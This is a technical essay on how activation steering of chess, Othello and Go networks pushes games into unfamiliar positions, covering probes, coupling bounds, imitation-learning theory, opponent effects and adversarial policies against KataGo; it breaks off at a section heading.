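# Off-distribution drift in the board positions reached by steered game agents

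## How a game-playing network is read and steered

When someone steers a game-playing neural network through a whole game, the board positions can grow less and less like those the network learned from. This is called off-distribution drift. Steering, or making an edit, means changing numbers inside the network while it runs to change its choice of move. One changed move leads to a different position, the opponent answers, and the network has to choose again. After twenty or thirty such exchanges, the board may look little like anything in the training games. Drift matters because researchers have mostly checked their tools for reading and steering networks on positions from existing games. Most of the work concerns chess and Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they trap.

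### From position to move

A policy network takes a game position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. A much-studied example is the network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela also has a value output, which estimates the result of the game, and the full engine runs a tree search that tries out many continuations before choosing a move. Interpretability researchers usually leave out the search and use the policy alone. This simplification matters for steering because a search might overrule a bad move that the edited policy favours, but without a search that move is played.

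Between input and output the network computes in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 of them after each of its 20 main layers, according to McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The layers in these networks do not start afresh each time. Each one computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

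x(l+1) = x(l) + correction that layer l computes from x(l)

The running total x is the residual stream. Later layers work from this total, so a vector added at one layer affects the computation in all the layers after it. This also holds for Leela, although the algebra is more complicated because Leela rescales the total after each addition.

A board-input network such as Leela receives the current position, while a move-history network such as Chess-GPT or Othello-GPT receives the list of moves so far and must infer the position from it. Chess-GPT, which Karvonen trained and studied in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), takes the text of a game record one character at a time. Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), takes one symbol per move, from a vocabulary of 60 playable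 squares.

The label "board-input" is slightly imprecise for Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture whose standard input holds the current board and the seven before it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this complication by using a version of Leela fine-tuned to take only the current board, with equivalent performance.

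How an edit persists depends on which of the two types of input the network takes. Leela processes each position separately, so an edit at move 12 affects move 13 only through the board (and, in the full version, the recent boards). Chess-GPT processes the whole game record, and Karvonen's skill edit acts at every character of it, including the opponent's moves, so edited activations from earlier in the game affect the current choice. A game record can also be unusual even if the board it leads to is ordinary. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which accepted a next move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board.

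### What the network was trained on

A network's training distribution is the set of positions it was trained on and how often each kind of position occurs. Three types of training games recur in this literature, and each produces a different distribution.

Leela learns from self-play. A search guided by a Leela network chooses each move, and training fits the policy to the share of visits the search gave each move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The training positions are therefore ones that strong play with search tends to produce. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero, they also added some randomness for variety and, in 80% of games, stopped play early if one side's expected score fell to 5% or less. This early stopping presumably leaves long, hopeless endings underrepresented.

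*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that when Leela's policy plays without search, it is weaker and reaches different positions from those in the games it imitates, even before anyone steers it. Measuring drift due to steering therefore requires the unsteered policy's own games as a baseline, as well as the training games.

Chess-GPT was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The average player rating in them is 1,690 Elo (the usual scale of chess strength), so the training data includes ordinary human mistakes. An unfamiliar position is better defined as one whose kind is rare or absent in that data, such as a king wandering up the board in the opening, than as any position the data doesn't contain. The broader definition would include almost every middlegame, even a standard structure with one pawn on a new square. Karvonen examined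 100 games that Chess-GPT had played and found that all of them had left the training data by the tenth turn. Nobody has a sharp criterion for whether positions are of the same kind, but any measurement of drift has to choose one.

The main version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million random legal games, which Li and colleagues describe as "reflecting no strategy". A pointless move is as likely to appear in this data as a strong one. As long as the moves stay legal, an edit is probably less likely to push this network out of its training distribution than to push Leela out of its own.

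A network's input type does not determine the type of game it learns from. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a board-input network that learned to predict human moves at a given rating. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained one move-history architecture on random games, human games and games played by the engine Stockfish.

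### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the game from a network's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has a list of weights w and an offset b, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, w is a list of weights, and w·h multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The function σ converts the score into a probability p, the concept readout, for instance "87% likely that the king is safe". Properties with several possible values get one list of weights per value. Karvonen's board probes classify each of the 64 squares as one of 13 contents (empty or one of twelve pieces) and are right for 99.6% of squares. The same method reached about 75% on a network with random weights, so only the improvement of about 25 percentage points is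 evidence of what the trained network learned.

The usefulness of an accurate probe depends on the network's input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, argue that a property counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not have read it directly from the input. Leela's input already specifies where each piece stands, so a probe for piece locations would show very little. Probes on networks that take the board as input are more informative about properties the network must compute, such as king safety or threats. Chess-GPT has to compute even the location of a pawn.

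A probe can read a property that the network doesn't use to choose its move. Balogh and Jelasity found that the board states their probes extracted had no causal role in next-move prediction in most of their models. A probe's training distribution can also differ from the network's, so a position that is routine for the network may be unlike any the probe was fitted on. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on human games, although AlphaZero had learned only from self-play. Karvonen trained the skill probe on turns 25 to 35.

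### Steering it with a vector

The basic edit replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where v, the steering vector, is a fixed direction in activation space, and α, the strength, is the number that multiplies it. A negative α pushes the other way. The rest of the network then runs as usual on h′.

Karvonen computed v for player skill in both of the common ways. The first subtracts a probe's weights for "low skill" from its weights for "high skill". The second subtracts the mean activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the mean over 2,000 games by strong ones. (Some methods instead use gradients to compute a new direction for each position.) Excessive steering strength made Chess-GPT output illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept to strengths at which more than 98% of moves remained legal.

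When applied to whole games, the averaging method can miss the choice that separates two styles of play. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) considers a network that receives only the current observation, and two courses of play that split at a single point. The activations at the split are identical in both, so any difference between the averages must come from situations reached after the choice. In a small test world with two routes to a goal, a vector of this kind left the preference for the upper route almost unchanged, at 41% compared with 43% without steering. A chess vector built from "aggressive" and "quiet" games could similarly encode the positions that aggression leads to, and do little to make the network play aggressively.

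A made-up network with only two activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (2, 2) over positions with a safe king and (0, 1) over positions with an exposed king. The steering vector for king safety is the difference between these averages, v = (2, 1). The probe uses the same direction, w = (2, 1), with b = −3.5, which puts its dividing line halfway between the two averages. On a board where h = (3, 1), the probe's score is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5, a readout of 97% safe. Suppose also that the rest of the network gives a quiet move a score equal to the first activation and an attacking move a constant score of 2. The quiet move then leads by 3 to 2. The softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the quiet move 73% and the attacking move 27%.

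Steering against king safety with α = −1 gives h′ = (1, 0). The quiet move now scores 1 and the attack scores 2, so the attack becomes the more likely choice, with a probability of 73%. The probe's readout drops to 18%, although the king on the board is just as safe as before. This happens because a probe applied after an edit partly measures the edit. With α = −3, the activations become (−3, −2) and the attack's probability rises above 99%. If both activations stay between −1 and 4 on every ordinary board, the later layers are now working on values that never occurred in training.

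### One position or a whole game

A single-position test steers the network on positions from existing games and looks only at the next move or a short solution. Sandmann and colleagues tested their steering of Leela on puzzles. Jiao and colleagues used fixed positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. In a full-game test, the steered network plays its moves and the opponent answers them.

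Karvonen ran both single-position and full-game tests, but on different edits, so even this work does not test the same edit in both settings. The single-position test deleted a piece from Chess-GPT's internal board in 5,000 positions and checked whether the model's next moves were legal with that piece gone. The full-game test applied the skill vector in 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting.

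Puzzle tests and full-game tests may not agree. When Miłosz and colleagues retrained Leela's network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo in playing strength. Retraining is not steering, but this result shows that puzzle performance can be a poor guide to full-game strength. Full-game results are harder to interpret, though, because a win rate combines the edit's direct effect on each move, the opponent's replies and any loss of reliability in strange positions.

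Unusual activations are easy to confuse with unusual board positions, but an edit can make the activations unusual while the board is ordinary, as in the example with α = −3. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a language model's steered activations almost surely match those of no real prompt. Prompts can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift along v nearly always lands between them. Legal chess positions are finite in number, so something similar probably holds for chess networks, though the proof does not cover them all. A mismatch may be harmless if it is small. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that the damage depends on distance, with later layers becoming less reliable as the steering strength grows.

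Play can also lead to unusual board positions, which may produce unusual activations even without an edit. In their most demanding test on Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, but the input was still an ordinary legal move list. The test therefore did not measure how well the network, or the edit, would work after an unusual sequence of real moves.

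Late in a steered game, the edit may shift activations that already come from an unusual board position. Tests on ordinary positions cover only the shift in activations, so it is unclear whether an edit that passes these tests still works in the unusual positions it helped bring about.

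## How changed moves add up to unfamiliar positions

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the king-safety edit from the earlier example makes a chess network push the pawn in front of its king at move 12, when it would otherwise have castled. The opponent replies by opening the centre. At move 13 the experimenter adds the same vector αv again, but the network now computes its activations h from a different board, so h + αv ends up somewhere else. The choice of moves has changed too, because castling behind that pawn no longer gives the king much shelter. Writing s(t) for the position before the agent's move t, one turn of the loop is

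s(t) → h → h + αv → agent's move → opponent's reply → s(t+1)

Some of the resulting changes are permanent, since pawns can't move backwards and captured pieces don't return. Others fade, for example when the king reaches safety on the other side of the board or a few exchanges lead to a standard endgame. How far a steered game drifts depends on how often the edit changes a move and how much of the change lasts.

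### How fast steered and unsteered games can separate

The total variation distance between two sets of move probabilities, p and q, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(m) − q(m)|, summed over all moves m

It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, such as "the agent moves a pawn". In the earlier example, the edit raised the attacking move from 27% to 73% and lowered the quiet move by the same amount, so the distance is 0.46. Let ε be the largest such distance between steered and unsteered play over all positions. (For a move-history network, "position" here has to mean the whole game record.)

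Now imagine two games side by side against the same opponent, one steered and one not. As long as the two positions are identical, it is possible to pair the random draws behind the two agents' choices so that both pick the same move with probability at least 1 − ε. If the opponent's random draws are shared as well, the opponent gives the same reply in both games. The games therefore stay identical until the two agents first disagree, and the chance that they have never disagreed in t − 1 moves is at least (1 − ε)^(t−1). Positions can only differ if the agents have disagreed, so before move t

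TV(steered positions, unsteered positions) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(t−1) ≤ (t − 1)ε

This is a coupling argument. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on improving an agent in small, safe steps, uses it to compare the agent before and after an update.

With an illustrative ε of 0.02 and 40 earlier moves, the bound is 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55, while the simpler linear version gives 40 × 0.02 = 0.80. Under the first bound, if 10% of unsteered games have an exposed king at move 41, at most 65% of steered games do.

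Strong edits quickly make the bound useless. At ε = 0.46, it passes 0.95 after five moves. The bound is also useless when the agent always plays its top-rated move, because the distance at each position is then either 0 or 1, and a single changed move anywhere makes ε equal to 1. Chess networks are commonly run this way. Sandmann and colleagues, for example, ran their tournaments both with and without random choice among moves.

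An average works better in these cases. The same coupling shows that the distance before move t is at most the sum, over the earlier moves, of the average TV on positions from unsteered games. If the edit changes the top move in 1% of the positions at each stage, the distance after 20 moves is at most 0.20. An experimenter can estimate this bound from unsteered games alone, by applying the edit at each position without playing the move it produces.

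Existing single-position tests don't directly measure how often steering changes a move in ordinary games. When Jiao and colleagues steered Maia-2 at its lowest ratings, it found the best move in 42.7% of positions, up from 14.4%, so steering must have changed its top move in at least 28% of them. But they had selected positions where Maia-2's choice depends on the rating it receives, so the rate in ordinary games is probably lower.

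*Trust Region Policy Optimization* also helps explain when single-position tests predict full-game results. Suppose the tests use positions from the unsteered agent's games and estimate how much each changed move would gain or lose if unsteered play followed. The sum of these effects approximates the effect of steering the whole game, and the error comes only from games where the two agents disagree at least twice. If a game's result is scored from 0 to 1, adding up the paper's bounds for 40 moves gives a maximum error of about 0.01 at ε = 0.002, but 0.98 at ε = 0.02, which is almost the whole range of possible results. These are worst cases, but they suggest that single-position tests can guarantee much about full games only when the edit is very weak.

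### What the bound leaves out

The bound compares steered play with unsteered play, whereas drift is a difference from the training distribution. The triangle inequality connects the two:

TV(steered, training) ≤ TV(steered, unsteered) + TV(unsteered, training)

The last term can be large before anyone steers the network, as with Leela's policy when it plays without search. It also depends on how varied the training games were. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes training data for the board game Hex in which the program generating the games played a random move in 10% of positions to make the positions more varied. Training on such data probably exposes a network to more of the odd positions that an edit could produce.

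The inequality is almost uninformative for exact middlegame positions. Nearly all of them are absent from the training data, so the distance from the training set is close to 1 with or without steering. Comparing features, such as the number of pawns or the king's location, is more useful. Grouping positions by features can never increase the total variation distance, so the coupling bound still holds for the feature distributions.

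The bound counts many harmless differences. If the edit only makes the agent push its h-pawn one square where it would have pushed its a-pawn, the positions differ but may be equally familiar. The bound also treats two games as permanently separate once the agents choose different moves, although the games can later reach the same position. For example, White can reach the same position by moving the d-pawn and then the c-pawn, or the c-pawn first.

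ε doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Thirty-six independent steps, each one unit left or right at random, typically end about 6 units from the start, while 36 steps in the same direction end 36 units away. An edit against king safety pushes in the same direction at every move, so it could produce much more drift than equally frequent random mistakes.

### When drift grows and when it levels off

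A model with just two states, familiar and unfamiliar, shows how much depends on whether games return. Suppose a game in familiar territory has a chance a of leaving it at each move, and a game in unfamiliar territory has a chance b of coming back. If all games start in familiar territory, the share in unfamiliar territory after n moves is

u(n) = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n]

The table uses a = 3% and three values of b. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated either chance for a steered agent.

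| Chance of return per move | After 10 moves | After 20 moves | After 40 moves | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 25% | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| 0% | 26% | 46% | 70% | 100% |

After ten moves the three cases are still fairly close, so a test on short games could easily miss the difference. With a 12% chance of return, the share has nearly levelled off by move 20, but with a 1% chance it is still rising at move 40, when many games are already over. With no chance of return, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − a)^n, which has the same form as the coupling bound.

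The edit probably makes the game more likely to leave familiar positions and, if it keeps exposing the king after that, less likely to return to them. Both chances would also vary over a real game, and familiarity is a matter of degree. If agents lose quickly in unfamiliar positions, ordinary games will be overrepresented among those still running at move 40, and drift will look smaller than it was.

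### What imitation learning adds

The best-developed theory of this kind of loop comes from imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the trained agent's actions change the situations it meets next, so they don't come from the same distribution as the expert's examples. They showed that the bound on its extra cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

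J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε is now the agent's error rate in situations from the expert's runs. T is squared because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to a situation the expert never reached. Training doesn't limit the agent's errors there, so one mistake could add cost at every remaining step. In some problems, the extra cost does grow this fast.

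The bound on extra cost is smaller if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the agent's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. With T = 40, ε = 0.02 and u = 2, this is 1.6, compared with 32 for the quadratic bound. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ε refers to different situations in the two bounds and is usually harder to keep low in those the agent reaches itself.

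Ross and colleagues saw the problem in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so an agent trained on its runs had no examples to copy when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck there. More of the same training data didn't help. Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the agent play, records what the expert would have done in the situations that came up, and retrains the agent on all the data so far. In a racing game, an agent trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Retraining a probe on positions from steered games would apply the same idea to reading a network.

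Foster, Block and Misra revised this picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) by studying imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the agent more when it gives the expert's action less probability. If the total payoff of a whole run stays within a fixed range, and the set of policies the agent could learn is not too complex, the number of expert runs needed does not have to grow with their length. The main result assumes that this set includes the expert's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), Rohatgi, Block and colleagues found that when it doesn't, the gap between the learned model and the best available one can grow with the length of the sequence. They proved that at least linear growth is unavoidable for next-token training methods.

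For a steered agent, the unsteered network can be treated as the expert and the moves changed by the edit as the mistakes. As before, the agent's moves determine which positions it reaches, which in turn affect its later moves, and test results give no guarantee outside the positions tested. Recoverability also applies, with u as the damage from one changed move if the unsteered network played the rest of the game.

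The quadratic bound needs adjusting for chess, because a game is scored once, at the end, rather than move by move. If results are scored from 0 to 1, steering can't lower the expected result by more than the probability that the steered and unsteered games diverge. This drop grows at most linearly with the number of moves.

The guarantee from the logarithmic loss doesn't apply to steered agents. It describes an agent fitted to examples, whose error rate shrinks as the examples accumulate. With a steering vector, the experimenter sets the amount of disagreement through the strength α, and collecting more games doesn't change it. The theory also assumes that the environment responds by fixed rules, which is reasonable for a fixed opponent but not for one that adapts to the steered agent's play.

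### New positions and unfamiliar positions

Counting positions that are missing from the training data is a poor way to measure drift. All 100 sampled Chess-GPT games had diverged from that data by the tenth turn, yet Karvonen reports that the larger version of the network makes legal moves 99.8% of the time.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how the novelty of positions changes over a game. They simulated 50 games by repeatedly choosing one of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves for each side. They counted a position as covered if it appeared in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players, or if it had seven or fewer pieces, because complete tables exist for those endgames. Coverage was high in the opening and lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were on the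 board. It began to rise again around move 49.

No one was steering these games, so finding the same novelty curve in a steered agent's games would not be evidence of drift. Comparing the agent with an unsteered baseline wouldn't help much around move 30 either, since nearly every position would be new in both sets of games.

When Pleiss and colleagues had each side play ten random moves, the resulting positions were new but still had many ordinary features, such as typical pawn structures. For their most unfamiliar set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) also uses situations very different from the training data, including games with shuffled starting positions. Positions in a steered game seem more likely to resemble those reached by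 random moves than those made by random placement, because the game begins normally and every position comes from legal play. But a persistent edit may produce unusual positions of a kind that random moves rarely produce.

### Possible measures of drift

The simplest measures count things on the board, such as each side's remaining material, doubled or isolated pawns, and the pawns sheltering each king. Pawn structure is a particularly good candidate because pawn moves can't be undone and because, as Pleiss and colleagues argue, it carries most of the familiar patterns in chess. An experimenter can compare these statistics at each move number across steered games, unsteered games and the training data. They are easy to interpret and don't depend on the network, but they miss any feature the experimenter didn't think to count. They can also miss odd combinations, such as a king in the middle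 of the board with an ordinary pawn structure and an ordinary set of pieces.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one standard way to turn such comparisons into a single number. It is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) uses it to compare chess models' play with that of particular champions. The average was 0.159 for Maia-2 and 0.101 for a version with search. But the models chose one move in each position from existing games, so the positions could not drift. Doing the same calculation at each move number on positions from complete games would measure drift.

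Another option is the likelihood of the move sequence. The unsteered network assigns a probability p to each move, and the average of −log p over the game measures how surprising the moves were. This suits Chess-GPT especially well, since it learned to predict game records. But the edit is meant to make unlikely moves more likely, so the agent's own moves will look surprising even if they lead to ordinary positions. A series of individually plausible moves can also end in a very unfamiliar position, which this measure would miss. And if the position is unfamiliar, the network's probabilities may be unreliable.

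It is also possible to measure distance inside the network. One would store the activations for a large sample of training positions and find the distance from each new position's activations to the nearest stored ones:

d(s) = min over stored positions i of ‖h(s) − h(i)‖

Here h(s) has to come from a run without the edit, or the distance will include the shift αv. If the network takes the move history as input, it has to process the whole game record again with no edit at any point.

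*The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on steering language models, sets a threshold for unusual distances. It separates movement along the steering direction from movement in other directions, and counts how often movement in those other directions exceeds the 99th percentile for the unmodified model. A similar threshold for chess would flag about 1% of ordinary positions, and drift would raise that share as the game goes on. The study also measures how much the model's predictions change, because distance alone doesn't show whether later layers are sensitive to a shift. But its "drift" is a change in activations on the same text, so it doesn't measure where the model's own outputs lead.

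Activation distance can miss unfamiliar positions. If the network doesn't detect what is odd about a position, its activations may be much like those for a normal one, and the distance would then be small precisely where the network is most likely to go wrong. Board statistics don't have this problem, so it would be sensible to use both. For any measure, the unsteered games should start from the same openings and be played against the same opponent as the steered ones, because each pairing of players may produce its own distribution of positions, as *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* notes.

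### Has anyone measured it?

No published study appears to have measured drift move by move in steered board games. Karvonen's 5,000-game tests nearly provide the data, but the paper reports win rates and does not compare the positions reached with and without the skill vector. Chess-GPT processed each game as a text record, so anyone who kept those records could measure the drift without playing new games. Karvonen also ran games that began with 20 random moves, but those moves created the unfamiliar positions, so the games don't show whether steering would have led to them.

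The nearest chess experiment mixes two players' moves without changing either network's activations. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) teams Maia, a network that predicts human moves, with Leela against Stockfish, and chooses at random whose recommended move the team plays. The paper acknowledges that this could lead Maia to positions outside its training distribution, and checks whether its recommendations still show typical human habits. Most of the habits appeared, including a preference for captures and checks, although Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards. This is mildly reassuring about Maia's style of play, but it doesn't show how unfamiliar the positions were, because the paper compared the two networks' recommended moves.

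The most direct evidence comes from robots. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tracks the activations of steered robot-control networks throughout a task and compares them with those from unsteered successes and failures. In successful steered runs, the activations stayed close to the average for unsteered successes throughout. In failed steered runs, they either shifted only part of the way toward that average or returned to the path typical of unsteered failures. So steering over many steps doesn't necessarily move a network steadily further from familiar activations. But the comparison uses only the two directions that best separate success from failure, so it could miss drift in other directions. The robots also had no opponent responding to their actions.

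## How the opponent's replies change the drift

The opponent makes half the moves in a steered game, so it strongly influences which positions come up. It may add to the difference between steered and unsteered games, depending on whether it chooses its moves the same way in both.

### What a fixed opponent cannot do

Call an opponent fixed if its replies depend only on the current position, with probabilities that stay the same from game to game. Let p(s) and q(s) be the chances that a steered and an unsteered game are at position s just after the agent's move, and let K(s′|s) be the chance that the opponent's reply turns s into s′. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and for each s the chances K(s′|s) add up to 1, so

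½ Σ_s′ |Σ_s [p(s) − q(s)] K(s′|s)| ≤ ½ Σ_s |p(s) − q(s)|

The total variation distance after a fixed opponent's reply can't be greater than the distance before it. This is a case of the data-processing inequality.

The opponent's reply can reduce the distance between the steered and unsteered distributions of positions. Suppose Black has a pawn on d4, and White moves the e-pawn two squares in 60% of steered games and 50% of unsteered ones, and one square in the rest. The distance after White's move is 0.10. If Black always captures the pawn, en passant where necessary, both moves lead to the same position and the distance falls to zero.

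Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, write the general step as a formula that averages the opponent's choices into the rules of the game:

P_ν(s′|s, a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b)

Here a is the agent's action, b is the opponent's, and ν gives the opponent's probabilities. To the agent, a fixed opponent is part of the environment, like dice.

The argument fails if the opponent behaves differently in steered games, for example because it has learned over ten games that this agent neglects its king. If K₁ and K₂ describe its replies in steered and unsteered games, the bound becomes

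TV after the reply ≤ TV before it + average of TV(K₁, K₂) over unsteered positions

A player who merely remembers earlier moves of the same game still counts as fixed, provided that "position" means the whole game record.

The argument also doesn't limit drift from the training distribution. The training games usually had a different opponent, so even a fixed opponent can lead the agent away from positions like those in training, with or without steering.

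### How a reply can make a small difference costly

Suppose the agent reaches a position where the opponent has two reasonable replies. The agent's expected score is 0.6 after the first and 0.3 after the second, which leads to positions the agent plays badly. Its expected score is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 against an opponent that picks the second reply 10% of the time, and 0.30 against one that always picks it.

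Suppose steered games reach this position 10 percentage points more often than unsteered games, and that the agent would otherwise have scored 0.6. Steering then lowers the agent's score by 0.003 points per game against the first opponent and by 0.03 against the second. The total variation distance before the reply is the same in both cases, but the loss is ten times as large against the second opponent. The distance still limits the loss, to at most 0.10 points here.

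Neither opponent has to adapt for this to happen, since the second may already prefer that kind of position. The recoverability number u, the largest loss that one changed move can cause, therefore depends on both the agent and the opponent and can't be measured for the agent alone.

### Copies, engines and humans

Balogh and Jelasity tested their move-history chess networks, which were not steered, against five ways of choosing the opponent's moves. Each game began with ten moves from the training data, and the opponent succeeded if the network ever chose an illegal move. The table shows the opponent's success rates against two of the networks. For the last column, each player made 30 random moves before the test began.

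| Opponent's choice of move | Trained on random games | Trained on human games | Human games, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any legal move, at random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The network's own favourite | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| The move the network finds least likely | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| The move that most confuses a board probe | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |

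An opponent that looked for errors caused far more illegal moves than one that looked for unlikely moves, which did no better than random play. Every opponent caused more illegal moves from the unfamiliar start. Illegal moves are only a rough proxy for bad play, but these results suggest that drift and a hostile opponent can compound each other.

A copy of the agent plays moves that resemble those in the agent's training games, but it is not always the safest opponent. It was the safest for the network trained on random games, whereas the network trained on human games made more illegal moves against its own top-ranked moves than against random ones. For a steered agent, it also matters whether the copy is steered, because two steered players would both push the game in an unusual direction.

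A strong engine chooses moves by its own evaluation, so it punishes an exposed king but doesn't look for the particular positions this network misjudges. It may also win before drift has gone far. Shorter games would make drift look milder without making the agent any more robust, so experimenters should report drift by move number, along with how many games are still running. A weak engine allows more drift, because it lets the agent's odd plans continue and adds odd moves of its own.

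Human replies are probably closer to the training data of Chess-GPT or Maia-2 than to that of Leela, which learned from self-play. But humans can notice a weakness and aim for it in the next game, so their replies can change from one game to the next.

If the opponent is a neural network, the steered agent's strange moves can take the opponent out of its training distribution too. The opponent may then blunder, and the steered agent will score better than the quality of its play warrants. Researchers could check for this by using a strong engine to evaluate the position before and after each of the opponent's replies.

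Results against one kind of opponent may not carry over to another. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a tournament among 20 agents trained to play a card game. The training method that did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based program and two language models) finished near the bottom when the agents played each other. The paper's tentative explanation is that training against fixed, varied opponents helps against outsiders, while training against copies helps against similar agents.

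### Opponents trained against one Go network

Experiments in Go, a game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them, provide the best evidence that an opponent alone can lead a strong network into positions it misjudges. Nobody steered the networks in these experiments.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies during its search, but it couldn't see the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

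The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, a second adversary, trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Search lowered the adversary's win rate to 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and to 72% in a smaller set of 50 games when it examined ten million.

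This adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server. It won by inducing KataGo to build a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, and then capturing the group. Such cyclic groups are normally very rare. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary started to prepare the trap at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the group until move 189. KataGo's predicted probability of winning was typically above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the six sample wins against KataGo without search lasted 345 to 385 moves. A trap this slow needs a long game, and chess games are much shorter.

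In an appendix, Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the mistake in KataGo's activations. They compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completed or broke the cycle but barely affected the real situation. In layer 26, a few channels (grids of activations covering the board) differed sharply within these pairs. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version retrained on cyclic positions. They no longer stood out when the cycle was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. These results show that a misjudged position can leave a localised trace, though the cause may lie in earlier layers. They don't show that the activations as a whole were unusual, because the researchers compared matched positions with each other, not with positions from ordinary games.

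The adversary was also specialised, winning only 6.1% of games against another Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A human expert who studied its games had more success and beat several programs with the same idea. When the researchers retrained the adversary against a newer KataGo, its win rate against the older version fell from 97% to 56%. Steering also changes a network's moves, so an adversary trained against the unsteered network could miss weaknesses that steering creates. A worst-case test would need an opponent trained against the steered network.

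Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, started a small share of training games from cyclic positions. It stopped the original adversary, but a retrained one beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, the retrained adversary won 27% of games, according to *Beyond the Board*. Another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions.

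The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended network's compute, then won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The third defence replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, and that network lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.

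Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but new attacks kept working, and most were variations on the same cyclic trap. Retraining a steered agent, or its probes, on positions from games against one opponent could have the same limitation.

### Unusual activations in simulated sports

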